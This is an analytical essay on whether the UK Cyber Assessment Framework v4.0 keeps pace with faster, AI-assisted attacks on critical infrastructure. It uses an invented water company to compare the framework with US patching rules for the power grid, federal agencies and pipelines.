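Outsiders generally can't see what these profiles demand. *Answers to your questions about the CAF for local government*, from the ministry responsible for local government (MHCLG), explains that the councils' profile has a security marking and that staff must sign in to read it. The restriction makes sense because a published profile would show attackers which defences an operator is allowed to lack. But it also means that residents, journalists and academics can't judge whether the target is demanding enough, and a council that meets its profile can't easily show the public what it has achieved.

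### What changed in version 4.0

Version 4.0 was the first update since April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC updates CNI Cyber Assessment Framework*. The NCSC wanted to close what it called a "widening gap" between the threats to critical services and the country's ability to defend against them. Its announcement listed four changes, and *Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) v4.0 Explained* (Hudson, 2025) counts 108 new indicators.

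The NCSC added an outcome on understanding attackers' methods and motives. For "partially achieved", an operator needs to know the common kinds of attack and how they might apply to its systems. For "achieved", it must work through the steps a capable and well-resourced attacker would take to reach a likely target, and identify what could stop the attacker at each step. For example, a water company might trace how an attacker could get from a supplier's stolen password to the pump controls, and find nothing along the route that would slow the attacker down.

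Another new outcome covers how software makers develop and support the products that an operator uses. At the top grade, the supplier must follow an established method for secure development and know which outside components its product contains. Someone must also monitor those components for new flaws throughout the product's life. The operator is graded on this outcome, although the supplier does most of the work. A small water company probably can't make a large software maker change its practices, though it can choose a different product next time.

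The NCSC also expanded the material on monitoring and on threat hunting, in which staff search for intruders that automatic tools have missed. Waller (2025), in *Introducing the Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, explains that this replaced a looser principle about spotting abnormalities. An operator that hunts only occasionally, for example after a tip-off, can get "partially achieved". For "achieved", hunting must be part of normal work, happen as often as the risk warrants, and focus on how attackers behave rather than on details they can easily change, such as internet addresses. Such hunting might uncover a group as patient as Volt Typhoon. Another new outcome requires an operator to know what normal behaviour looks like on its systems, so that its staff can recognise abnormal behaviour.

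The fourth change is wider coverage of AI-related risks throughout the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Updates Cyber Assessment Framework to Build UK CNI Resilience*. But the term "AI" doesn't appear in the framework, and the relevant indicators are few and general.

One indicator is relevant to attackers who use AI. To achieve the outcome on risk management, an operator must anticipate technological developments that someone could use to harm its systems. A model that writes exploits is clearly such a development, but the operator has to recognise this itself. The indicator applies only at the top grade. At "partially achieved", risk assessments need only reflect known and well-understood threats, although the operator should carry out a new assessment when a change in the threat could affect its service.

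Other indicators cover operators' own use of AI, under the term "automated decision-making technologies". An operator must restrict what such a system can do, so that it can't harm the systems behind the essential service. If software sets the chlorine dose at a treatment works, for instance, engineers might fix upper and lower limits that it cannot change. The operator must also understand how the technology works and be able to replicate its decisions. This could be difficult with a language model, which may give different answers to the same question. These requirements also apply only at the top grade, so an operator whose profile asks for "partially achieved" on secure design and configuration could connect an AI system to its plant without having to meet either.

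Each regulator decides when its own operators must move to version 4.0. HTN's *Four updates to Cyber Assessment Framework focus on AI cyber risks* (2025) reports that the NCSC encouraged organisations to adopt it. However, the NCSC published the new version without the accompanying profiles, so MHCLG told councils to keep assessing themselves against version 3.2 and planned to begin moving them to 4.0 from September 2026.

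The NCSC doesn't appear to have replaced version 4.0 during 2026, though the framework's web pages now include a *Core Profile*. The NCSC has said it is working on a new version to match the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, so some operators may have to change versions twice within a few years.

### What assessments have found

The best public evidence comes from central government. Departments identified 72 IT systems as critical to their most important services in 2023 and 2024, according to Computing's *UK ‘falling significantly behind’ cybersecurity goals, NAO*. GovAssure had independently assessed 58 of them by August 2024 and found significant gaps, according to *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* by the National Audit Office (NAO), the public spending watchdog. The gaps created an "extremely high" risk, according to findings quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's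 *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes*.

Many of the weaknesses were in basic controls. The National Audit Office (NAO) report *Government cyber resilience* (2025) lists asset management, monitoring and response planning among the controls with low maturity. Departments had at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were. One in three cyber security roles in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24, and in several departments more than half of cyber team posts were vacant. Gareth Davies, the head of the NAO, told Computer Weekly that the government would struggle to catch up until it dealt with the skills shortage, strengthened accountability and managed legacy IT better. The government had aimed to protect its most important systems by 2025, and the NAO thought even 2030 would be ambitious.

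These findings concern departments, so they don't show how water or power companies would score. They do show that a CAF assessment can find serious weaknesses in important systems. Whether anyone fixes them depends on money, staff and pressure from above, which a grade doesn't directly provide.

The finding on asset management is also a reason to doubt self-assessment. An operator can't track the flaws in a server that is missing from its inventory, so when it grades its own vulnerability management, it will leave that server out and may, in good faith, give itself too high a grade. The worse its records are, the more it is likely to overrate itself. Under GovAssure, the department and the reviewer grade the same system, so comparing their grades could help show how far departments overrate themselves, and on which outcomes.

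### An example water company

Northmere Water is an invented company that supplies drinking water to 600,000 customers. It updates its office computers and the devices that connect it to the internet once a month. It can update the control systems at its treatment works and pumping stations only during its annual maintenance shutdown. Its security staff work from 8am to 5pm on weekdays, so nobody is watching for 123 hours a week. An outside supplier maintains the pump control software through a permanent remote connection, which bypasses Northmere's own login checks and monitoring.

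Northmere barely gets "partially achieved" on vulnerability management. It tracks published flaws, tests its systems every year, and has a funded plan to replace its oldest controllers. When a manufacturer releases a fix for a controller, Northmere restricts access to the affected equipment until the next shutdown, which could be almost a year away. "Partially achieved" allows this for equipment that outsiders can't reach. But Northmere updates its internet-facing devices only once a month, and an assessor who thinks that is too slow would have to grade Northmere "not achieved", however good the rest of its work is.

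The second outcome, generating alerts, concerns whether an operator reliably spots signs of an attack in its monitoring data. Northmere's software runs all the time and isolates malware it recognises. Staff check the logs every working morning, use the software much as the vendor supplied it, and look for unusual behaviour when they have time. This matches "partially achieved". For "achieved", Northmere would have to monitor its logs continuously in near real time and tune its alerts to its own systems. The indicators don't require a person to be on duty, so a company could argue that software alone provides continuous monitoring. But if the software raises an alert at 5.30pm on a Friday about something it can't deal with, nobody at Northmere will see the alert until Monday morning.

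Northmere gets "not achieved" for managing its supply chain, even though its contract with the supplier contains sensible security obligations and the supplier takes security fairly seriously. One failing indicator is normally enough for that result, and one of them is supplier access that is unrestricted, unmonitored or bypasses the operator's own controls. The supplier's connection would also count against Northmere under secure design, where a failing indicator covers remote access that bypasses network controls.

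If Northmere's regulator asked for "partially achieved" on all three outcomes, Northmere would have to change how its supplier gets access, which might not cost much. It could send the supplier's engineers through its own login system, switch their access on only when they have work to do, and record what they do. The regulator would be asking for much more if it wanted "achieved" on alerts and took this to mean that somebody must always be on duty. Keeping one person on shift for all 168 hours of the week takes about four and a half full-time staff at 37.5 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness, while Northmere's present hours need little more than one.

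## Where faster attacks strain the assessed outcomes

Supporters of outcome-based assessment argue that it doesn't need rewriting when attackers change, because the outcomes aren't tied to a particular technology or attacker. If attackers get faster, an operator must also get faster to keep its grade.

Assessed outcomes can keep up with faster attacks only if somebody decides how quickly operators must act. The CAF's indicators use words such as "promptly" and "at regular intervals" without giving a number. An assessor who has to decide whether nine days is prompt will probably consider how quickly similar operators act and how long attackers have usually taken. Both impressions come from years when people did nearly all the work of attack and defence. *SoK*, a research review from Australia's national science agency (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), lists human-paced decision-making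 among the assumptions on which operators have historically secured critical infrastructure.

Some indicators require an operator to respond to new threats, but most of them apply only at the top grade, "achieved". At that grade, an operator must review its security policies whenever the threat changes and take immediate protective measures when intelligence indicates a heightened risk. At "partially achieved", it must reassess its risks, but it needs to review its policies only after a major incident, and nothing requires it to act quickly on the reassessment. A regulator whose profile mostly requires "partially achieved" therefore gets much less automatic adaptation than the argument implies.

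### The exposure window

Northmere Water, the invented company from the previous section, updates its internet-facing devices once a month. Suppose the manufacturer of Northmere's remote login device publishes a fix on day 0, just after a monthly update. Someone has a working exploit on day 1 and Northmere installs the fix on day 30, so its exposure window is 29 days.

The average number of flaws open at any time is the number per year multiplied by the days each stays open, divided by 365. With 12 flaws like this a year, the average is 12 × 29 / 365, or about one, and with 36 it is about three. If the flaws appear at random times, Northmere has at least one open on about 61% of days with 12 flaws a year and about 94% with 36.

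These figures assume the longest wait that monthly updating allows. Manufacturers publish fixes throughout the month, so the window would average about 14 days and the number of open flaws about 0.5 or 1.4. Northmere can update the equipment at the treatment works only once a year, so the average wait there is six months, and 12 flaws a year would leave about six open at any time.

AI can make this worse by increasing the number of flaws and producing exploits sooner. If the exploit had appeared on day 15 instead of day 1, Northmere's window would have been 15 days. The earlier exploit nearly doubles the window, although Northmere has done nothing differently. An assessor who looks only at how long Northmere takes to install patches would see no change.

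Faster patching can more than make up for a larger number of flaws. If Northmere installed each fix on day 3, 36 flaws a year would leave an average of 0.2 open, far fewer than 12 flaws a year leave under monthly updating. But if attackers have an exploit a week before the fix comes out, the operator is vulnerable for at least that week, however quickly it patches.

### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

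According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's threat researchers found that the average time between a patch's release and the first known exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024. They estimate minus seven days for 2025. A negative number means exploitation started before the patch was available.

The average includes only flaws that attackers have exploited, and a few zero-days that they used for months before anyone noticed could pull it well below zero. The typical patch therefore doesn't necessarily come a week too late.

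The security company Rapid7 instead measures the time from the publication of a flaw to the day CISA, the American cyber security agency, adds it to a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited (Rapid7, 2026). The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5, according to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*. The first attack normally happens earlier than this measure suggests, because CISA needs evidence of exploitation before it lists a flaw. The mean is much higher than the median because some flaws reach the list long after publication.

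The two companies' figures are hard to compare because they measure the time between different events, but both show attackers getting faster. By either measure, monthly updates seem slow for a device that anyone on the internet can reach.

Neither measure shows how much of the change is due to AI. Most of the fall in Google's figure happened before 2025. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Both series also end before Anthropic, OpenAI and others released the models that did so well in AISI's tests.

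Attackers exploit only a small share of flaws. Rapid7 confirmed exploitation of 146 newly disclosed severe flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024, but puts the exploitation rate at 0.8% of disclosures. An operator that can tell which flaws attackers will choose could therefore leave most of the others for later. This may get harder, since the rate has risen from below 0.1% in 2022 and attackers have less reason to be selective when exploits take less work to develop.

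### Official advice on AI-found flaws

Governments spent much of 2026 telling organisations to prepare for many more patches. In May, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned of a coming "patch wave" in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026). Software makers have built up decades of technical debt, or problems they put off fixing to release products sooner. Skilled people can now use AI to find and exploit those problems quickly. Whitehouse expects a "forced correction", in which makers fix much of the backlog in a short time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*.

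The surge in vulnerability disclosures seems to have started. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you ready for the patch wave* (2026) reports that disclosures had already reached record levels in 2026 and that AI was a major contributor.

Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to install updates by default, automatically where they can, with exceptions for safety-critical systems. Where they can't automate, they should fix the riskiest flaws first. They should patch a critical flaw immediately if attackers are already exploiting it, particularly on an internet-facing system. If a product no longer gets updates, they should replace it or bring it back within support.

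Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC also recommended that operators of essential services use the CAF. This is slightly circular, because an operator that reads the warning to find out what "promptly" now means is referred back to the framework that uses the word. But the advice on flaws under active attack gives assessors a firmer basis for judgment, and an operator that left such a flaw open on an internet-facing system for a month would now struggle to argue that it had acted promptly.

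New Zealand's NCSC gave similar advice in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*. It told defenders to patch often, starting with internet-facing systems, and to divide networks into segments so that a breach can't spread.

NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (18 June 2026) goes further, telling organisations to assume that attackers will compromise them, because zero-days can be hard to prevent or even detect and AI leaves less time to patch newly published flaws. It advises them to watch for suspicious behaviour, have a good response plan, and take as many systems as possible off the internet, especially administrators' login pages, legacy systems and anything connected to operational technology. It also warns that organisations using AI to look for flaws in their own code need enough capacity to sort and fix what it finds.

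In Risky Business' *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, Whitehouse similarly says that faster patching can only help organisations so much, and that they will also need fewer internet-facing systems and better network design.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that defenders should use AI too. If they continue to rely mainly on workflows that run at human speed, attackers will exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. But the strongest results for AI-based defence still come from pilots and controlled settings, as the paper acknowledges, so a small water company can't count on it yet.

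### The October scramble over PHP

In October 2026, operators had to put this advice into practice because of two critical flaws in PHP, the web programming language. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let someone without a password run code on a web server.

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside security audit found one of the flaws in 2024. PHP's developers took no action then because they couldn't agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. On 11 August 2026, after researchers had scanned PHP with AI tools, the security company Calif reported both flaws. OpenAI and two security companies found the same flaws in their own audits.

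The fix came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. The CAF's outcome on vulnerability management covers only publicly known flaws, so an operator could have had the top grade throughout those 71 days and still been vulnerable. Several teams found the same flaws, which suggests that a capable attacker could have found them too.

Shortly before the patch was released, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and another company shipped software containing the fix a few hours early, which gave attackers a chance to study it. The first exploitation attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patch, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026).

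Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. The US National Security Agency urged owners to disconnect unpatched systems, according to *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (Rijo, 2026). CISA told organisations to list their PHP systems and patch them immediately, starting with those on the internet, according to *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026).

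The damage seems to have been limited, at least at first. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted attack requests from 1,187 internet addresses in five days, but found no mass exploitation because no public exploit worked reliably on a standard PHP set-up. CrowdSec sells a product that blocks such attacks and sees only its customers' traffic. Arghire reports mass activity soon after the patch, which fits CrowdSec's data if there were many attempts and few successes.

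The fix came out on a Wednesday, mid-afternoon in Britain. If Northmere's customer website ran on PHP, its staff would have had roughly two hours before going home. Under its normal routine, Northmere might not have installed the fix for another four weeks. To install it sooner, it would have needed an emergency procedure and a reliable list of where it used PHP. Keeping such a list is a basic task that government departments did badly in their CAF assessments.

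Many owners had no patch to install. PHP's developers fixed only versions 8.2 and later, and at least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions that no longer get updates. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. Owners of these systems have to replace the software, shield it or take it offline, so it makes little sense to ask whether they patch promptly.

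### Why plant equipment waits for its patches

Patching a pump controller is much harder than patching a website. Engineers have to agree a time with the plant's operators and maintenance staff, stop the process or switch to back-up control, test the new version, ideally on identical equipment, and get the manufacturer to confirm that it works with the existing set-up. Planned shutdowns happen only every 6 to 18 months, so even a critical flaw may stay open for that long, according to SEQRED's *Vulnerability management in OT environments*. SEQRED sells security services, but others describe the same constraints. Thapa and colleagues mention continuous operation, short testing windows and legacy equipment. Older UK Government guidance warns that operators may be unable to test patches before putting them on live systems, and so should consider other protection.

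Caution about updating safety-critical systems is reasonable, and it is why the NCSC exempts them from its advice to update by default. But if AI finds many more flaws, engineers would have more fixes to test in the same annual shutdown, and some fixes would probably have to wait for the next one.

Between shutdowns, the operator of this equipment relies on temporary protection, such as a firewall rule, and on keeping intruders away from the controllers, so the patching outcome has never depended on speed. Assessors should probably spend less time on the date of the last patch and more on whether the temporary protection would stop an intruder already in the office network.

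### Nights and weekends

Northmere's security staff work 45 of the 168 hours in a week, so nobody is watching 73% of the time. The faster an intrusion is, the more likely it is to fit entirely within those unwatched hours. If an intrusion starts at a random moment, the chance that it starts and finishes while nobody is on duty is about 23% if it takes 24 hours, 49% if it takes eight hours, and 70% if it takes one hour.

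Attackers can also choose when to start. One who begins at 5pm on a Friday has 63 hours before staff return at 8am on Monday. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt on AISI's hardest simulated network took 15.4 hours, so at that pace it could finish by 8:30am on Saturday.

Criminals were already getting faster without much help from AI. Many ransomware attacks involve two groups, one that breaks in and another that takes over to steal data and lock files. According to Kutscher, the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

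The 22 seconds covers only the time before the hand-off to a second group, which still has to find its way around the network. Rapid7 estimates that ransomware groups get from access to data theft in hours. But the faster hand-off has removed a pause that part-time defenders could use. In 2022, staff who cleaned up a minor infection the same morning would often have prevented the hand-off. Kutscher now advises treating even routine malware alerts as a sign that a more serious intrusion is about to follow.

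Northmere checks its logs every working morning. That is regular enough for "partially achieved", but an assessor can learn little from it about whether Northmere's staff would stop an attack. Even the top grade doesn't clearly require a person on duty.

One monitoring indicator does adapt to faster attackers. An operator fails the outcome on the skills of its monitoring staff if they are overwhelmed by the number of alerts. If AI lets attackers send twice as many attacks, the same team with the same tools could fall from "partially achieved" to "not achieved". Supporters expect outcomes to work this way, and this indicator does because it concerns whether staff can cope rather than how often they check.

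Some intruders stay hidden for months. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases the median was 122 days. Against intruders like these, knowing what to look for matters more than having staff on at night. Some spies stayed for nearly 400 days, and because many organisations delete their logs after 90, investigators could not find out how the spies had got in. The CAF requires a "suitable" retention period for logs, so assessors must also judge for themselves how long is long enough.

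### Suppliers and deceived staff

Northmere's pump supplier has a permanent connection that bypasses Northmere's own controls, so anybody who steals the supplier's password can use the connection at any hour. Kutscher reports that attackers have been breaking into software suppliers, stealing the digital keys the suppliers hold and using them to enter customers' systems. If AI helps attackers do this more often, each supplier connection becomes more dangerous.

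For "partially achieved", a supplier must show that its security is appropriate for "common threats". This phrase should cover more methods as advanced ones become common, which is a strength of the framework. But an operator usually learns about a supplier's security from a contract or a questionnaire, and it may not ask again for a year or more. Restricting the supplier's access avoids this problem. If Northmere switches the connection on only for agreed work, a stolen password is useless for most of the week, however quickly the attacker acts.

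Staff training also looks weaker as a defense. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, voice phishing (deceiving someone over the phone) accounted for 11% of intrusions and deceptive emails for 6%. Attackers often call an IT help desk, pretend to be an employee and persuade the staff to reset a login. CSIS warns that AI makes such deception far more effective, for example through deepfakes, which realistically imitate a person's voice or face.

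The CAF's training outcome covers whether staff follow suitable training and whether the operator checks that it works. Treating training as a "silver bullet" is rightly considered a sign of failure, because no amount of training will let a help desk worker recognise every fake voice. A rule that staff must call back on a known number before resetting a login is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on how convincing the caller sounds.

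### Outcomes that depend less on speed

Removing a system from the internet protects it from direct online attacks, however fast the attacker works. Under the secure design outcome, operators should minimise what attackers can reach and ensure that no single flaw can disrupt the essential service. This includes unpublished flaws, so the secure design outcome covers the 71 days in the PHP case that the patching outcome did not cover.

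NHS Digital's *Principle B4 system security* sets the expected grade for secure design at "partially achieved", which is below the top grade. At that grade, an operator needs strong defences where its network meets the outside world but doesn't have to put its essential systems in a separate, more trusted zone.

Separating the plant from the office is similar. At "partially achieved", the two can share a network if there is a buffer zone between them. At "achieved", the plant has its own infrastructure and its own user accounts. Separate accounts matter because an administrator's password stolen in the office might also work in the plant. If it does, the buffer zone won't delay an intruder for long, and frontier models have become good at this part of an intrusion. Separation therefore protects the plant well at "achieved" but less well at "partially achieved".

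Faster attacks strain manual operation least. An operator must have back-up arrangements that let it continue the essential service, possibly at a reduced level, when its main systems fail. Northmere's staff might run pumps from local panels and test the water by hand. An attacker can't interfere with this over a network, but it requires enough people who know how to do it and have practised recently.

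Recovery depends on back-ups that survive the attack. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now target back-up systems, login services and the software that manages virtual machines, so that victims must pay or rebuild from nothing. He recommends keeping back-ups outside the company's main login system, in storage that nobody can alter. Under the CAF, operators must protect and test their back-ups, and their exercises must cover every part of the response. An operator that has timed a full restoration can estimate how long its systems would be down.

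Scale is a bigger problem than speed for these last two outcomes. Operators are supposed to arrange outside help, such as specialist responders, for a serious incident. This works when only one water company is attacked. If attackers use AI to hit thirty companies at once, all thirty might call the same few responders, and neighbouring companies would have no spare staff to lend. A single operator's assessment would not show this, so regulators would have to look for it across the whole sector.

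Assessors could test most of these judgements without a new version of the framework. The table lists the kinds of evidence they might ask for.

| Outcome | Against faster attackers | Evidence an assessor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability management, internet-facing systems | Weakens | For each critical flaw this year, the days from the first known exploit to the fix |
| Vulnerability management, plant equipment | Was already weak | A test showing that the temporary protection blocks the attack |
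| Generating alerts | Weakens most if nobody is on duty | The time before a person responds to a test alert on a Sunday night |
| Supply chain | Weakens if access is permanent | A log of supplier sessions and who approved them |
| Staff training | Weakens | The result of a test call to the help desk |
| Secure design | Holds | A scan from outside of everything that answers on the internet |
| Separating office and plant | Holds at "achieved" | An attempt to log in to the plant with an office administrator's account |
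| Response and recovery capability | Holds, unless many operators need help at once | The date when staff last ran a site by hand |
| Back-ups | Holds if attackers can't delete them | A timed restoration |

### Do well-executed basics still stop most attacks?

Many specialists think the concern about speed is overdone. Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from fundamental human and systemic failures. Mandiant (2026) concludes that organisations should prepare for AI but that mastering the fundamentals remains critical. The Isle of Man's agency points out that criminals rarely need a zero-day when so many unpatched systems are available. The attackers who thawed food in French supermarkets needed only default passwords.

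Official advice mostly agrees. The NCSC recommended keeping devices up to date, limiting administrators' access and backing up important data when it published its annual report in November, according to ABC News. Skeath and Cooper-Ponte find in *Updating Cybersecurity Fundamentals for the Frontier AI Era* that many of the new expectations from regulators and agencies build on established fundamentals and don't require new frameworks. On this view, operators should properly carry out what the CAF already asks of them.

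This argument is strong, particularly for operators like Northmere. Northmere's most serious weakness is the supplier's connection, which would have been a bad idea even in 2015. Fixing it would be cheap and would help against every kind of attacker. A regulator that focused on frontier models while operators left connections like this open would have its priorities wrong.

But Mandiant's cases show only how attackers got into organisations that had failed at something basic, not how well other organisations would resist a determined attacker. Attackers start with the easiest targets, so most intrusions would involve basic failures even if they could also beat better defences. The cases are also all from 2025. In AISI's tests a year later, the best models got through a network that followed many recommended practices, although nobody was monitoring it.

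The harder problem is defining "well-executed". Keeping devices up to date is a basic measure, and a company that patched its internet-facing systems every month could once fairly claim to do it well. It no longer can, because the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its addition to CISA's list is five days. The basic measures are still right, but some now have to happen within days, or at 2am, and an operator can't learn that from the word "promptly".

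## Outcomes or fixed minimum rules

A regulator that finds "promptly" too vague could replace it with a number. Suppose the maker of Northmere's remote login device publishes a fix. Under an outcome rule, Northmere must install it promptly, and an assessor later judges whether it did. Under a fixed rule with a limit of, say, 14 days, Northmere breaks the law if it takes any longer, whatever its reasons. A regulator can also combine the two by requiring prompt action within 14 days at most. The assessor could then still find that 13 days was too slow for a flaw under active attack. If assessors automatically pass any fix installed within 14 days, the combined rule has the same effect as the fixed rule but requires more paperwork.

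American authorities have the most experience with fixed rules, and their results differ a good deal between sectors.

### The 35-day cycle on the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's (NERC) mandatory standard for patching on the grid is *CIP-007-6*. It allows 35 days between checks for new patches and another 35 days to act on them, so a patch released the day after a check can wait 69 days for action. Rapid7 found a median of five days between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited.

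Owners sort their systems by how badly a failure would affect the grid. NERC's *CIP-007-7*, the successor standard, exempts companies that have no high-impact or medium-impact systems, and low-impact systems have lighter duties under other standards. Sorting systems this way concentrates effort where a single failure would do the most harm. The case for it is weaker if AI lets an attacker hit thirty small sites at once, because together they might affect the grid as much as a large one.

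NERC revises its standards slowly. The successor came out of a project that began in 2016. In February 2026, Texas RE, which monitors compliance with the standards in Texas, was still guiding companies through the old version in *Security Patch Management* (2026). The project was mainly about virtualisation (running several simulated computers on one machine). Even so, a regulator that needs about ten years to update its rules for a common office technology probably can't update a patch deadline fast enough to keep up with attackers.

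The standard also encourages owners to focus on dates. Texas RE suggests reminders, peer reviews and tools that automatically log when staff finished each check. These help an owner pass an audit, but they don't show whether an attacker could still use the flaw. *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018), from ReliabilityFirst, another regional body, points out that the requirement covers only flaws that have a released patch. It recommends tracking other flaws too, but an owner that ignores them still complies. In October 2026, many owners of old PHP versions had a critical flaw and no patch to evaluate.

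A commentator on Energy Central, an industry website, objects that owners must patch or mitigate a flaw even if it poses almost no risk. Owners must also check every product every 35 days, including products whose makers hardly ever release a patch, which the commentator thinks wastes a huge amount of time and money. The complaint is fair, but the checks are also useful because they require owners to have a complete list of their products. British government departments did badly in their CAF assessments partly because they lacked such a list.

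### Federal deadlines of three days

When CISA began its list of exploited flaws in 2021, it ordered federal agencies to fix each flaw by a set date. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

CISA replaced that order on 10 June 2026 with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. One reason CISA (2026) gives is that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. The deadline for each flaw now depends on the answers to four yes-or-no questions, and CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations. The directive binds only federal agencies, but the table shows what it would require of Northmere.

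| Flaw at Northmere | On CISA's list | Reachable from the internet | Attack can be automated | Attacker gains full control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote login device, newly published | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days |
| The same device, once attacks begin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Customer website, minor | No | Yes | No | No | 60 days |
| Pump controller, no known attacks | No | No | Yes | Yes | 60 days |
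| The same controller, once attacks begin anywhere | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Office program, minor | No | No | No | No | Next major upgrade |

This fixed rule accounts for risk, so it avoids the main complaint about the grid standard. It can also apply before an attack, since a serious flaw in the login device gets a three-day deadline from the start. CISA found that only 1% of flaws at one large agency fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. A tighter deadline for a few flaws could therefore mean less work overall.

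The pump controller is the difficult case because Northmere can update it only at its annual shutdown, but its deadline drops from 60 days to three as soon as somebody exploits the flaw anywhere. Agencies with severe difficulties can contact CISA, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A regulator that copied the table for water companies would need a much clearer exception.

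Wiley's lawyers call three days "extremely aggressive" and note that it assumes a patch or other remedy already exists. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expected three-day deadlines to come up often and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them, according to a LinkedIn post reported by CyberScoop. Recent figures support his doubt, as organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days. These figures cover organisations in general, most of which had no legal deadline, so they show how hard the work is but not whether deadlines help.

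Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new timelines, so nobody knows yet whether they can. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, has given suppliers the same deadline to adopt matching rules. For everyone else, the government has issued only advice. In September the FBI urged organisations to replace quarterly updates with continuous patching based on risk (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*).

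### Pipelines, from fixed steps to approved plans

Before the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had voluntary guidelines for pipelines and did not track who followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). Within three weeks of the attack, the TSA issued a mandatory directive on reporting and assessment. It issued a more technical directive in July 2021.

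TSA kept the technical requirements secret, but an industrial security specialist told SecurityWeek that one of them was a complete reset of passwords on operational technology. GPA Midstream (2021) and six other trade associations wrote that operators might have to choose between complying and operating safely. They also complained that TSA had left technical questions unanswered as the deadlines approached and had not shared the intelligence that made it consider the rules urgent. According to Pipeline & Gas Journal (2022), many operators spent thousands of hours and millions of dollars on compliance and still asked for extensions or substitute measures because they couldn't meet every requirement.

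Trade associations can be expected to oppose expensive rules, but some specialists with no obvious interest in lighter regulation agreed with them. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, said TSA had "screwed this up" in every sense, as quoted in The Record's *TSA to change cybersecurity rules for pipelines following industry criticism*.

In July 2022 TSA rewrote the technical directive around four outcomes (TSA, 2022). Operators must keep the plant running safely if an attacker compromises the office network, and vice versa. They must also control access, monitor continuously, and patch in a timely manner according to risk. The new version replaced the compulsory password reset with a requirement that each operator have a schedule for resets.

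TSA avoided a rule as vague as "promptly" by requiring each operator to write a plan describing its measures and timetable. TSA approves the plan, and inspectors then check the operator against it. Under TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024), the operator sets its own deadlines for each category of patch and must prioritize flaws on CISA's list. If a patch would severely degrade operations, the operator must describe other protection and say when it will be in place. The operator must also assess at least a third of its measures each year, and all of them over three years.

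An operator therefore knows in advance how many days it has, and the deadline suits its equipment. The weakness is that if TSA approves a slow timetable, slow patching is compliant. The operator must ask to amend the plan when it permanently changes its measures, for example after finding that one is ineffective, but nothing clearly requires an amendment just because attackers have become faster.

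The pipeline case also shows a trade-off between speed and consultation. TSA acted within weeks by using an emergency power to skip public comment, but it had to replace the resulting rule after a year. It has since renewed the directives annually, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025). TSA proposed a permanent version, open to public comment, in November 2024 and had still not finished it in June 2026.

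That proposal would cover about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. This averages $7.3 million each, but most of the bus companies would only have to report incidents and should pay far less. Although the proposal moves to outcome-based rules, the American Gas Association (2025) still called some of its requirements "ineffectively prescriptive".

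### A code of practice above the CAF

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add two layers between the law and the CAF. One is a statement of strategic priorities for the twelve regulators. It would not change any operator's grades directly, but ministers could use it to push regulators towards stricter profiles, for instance by making it a national objective to take control systems off the internet. The government would have to report to Parliament each year on what regulators had done towards the statement's objectives.

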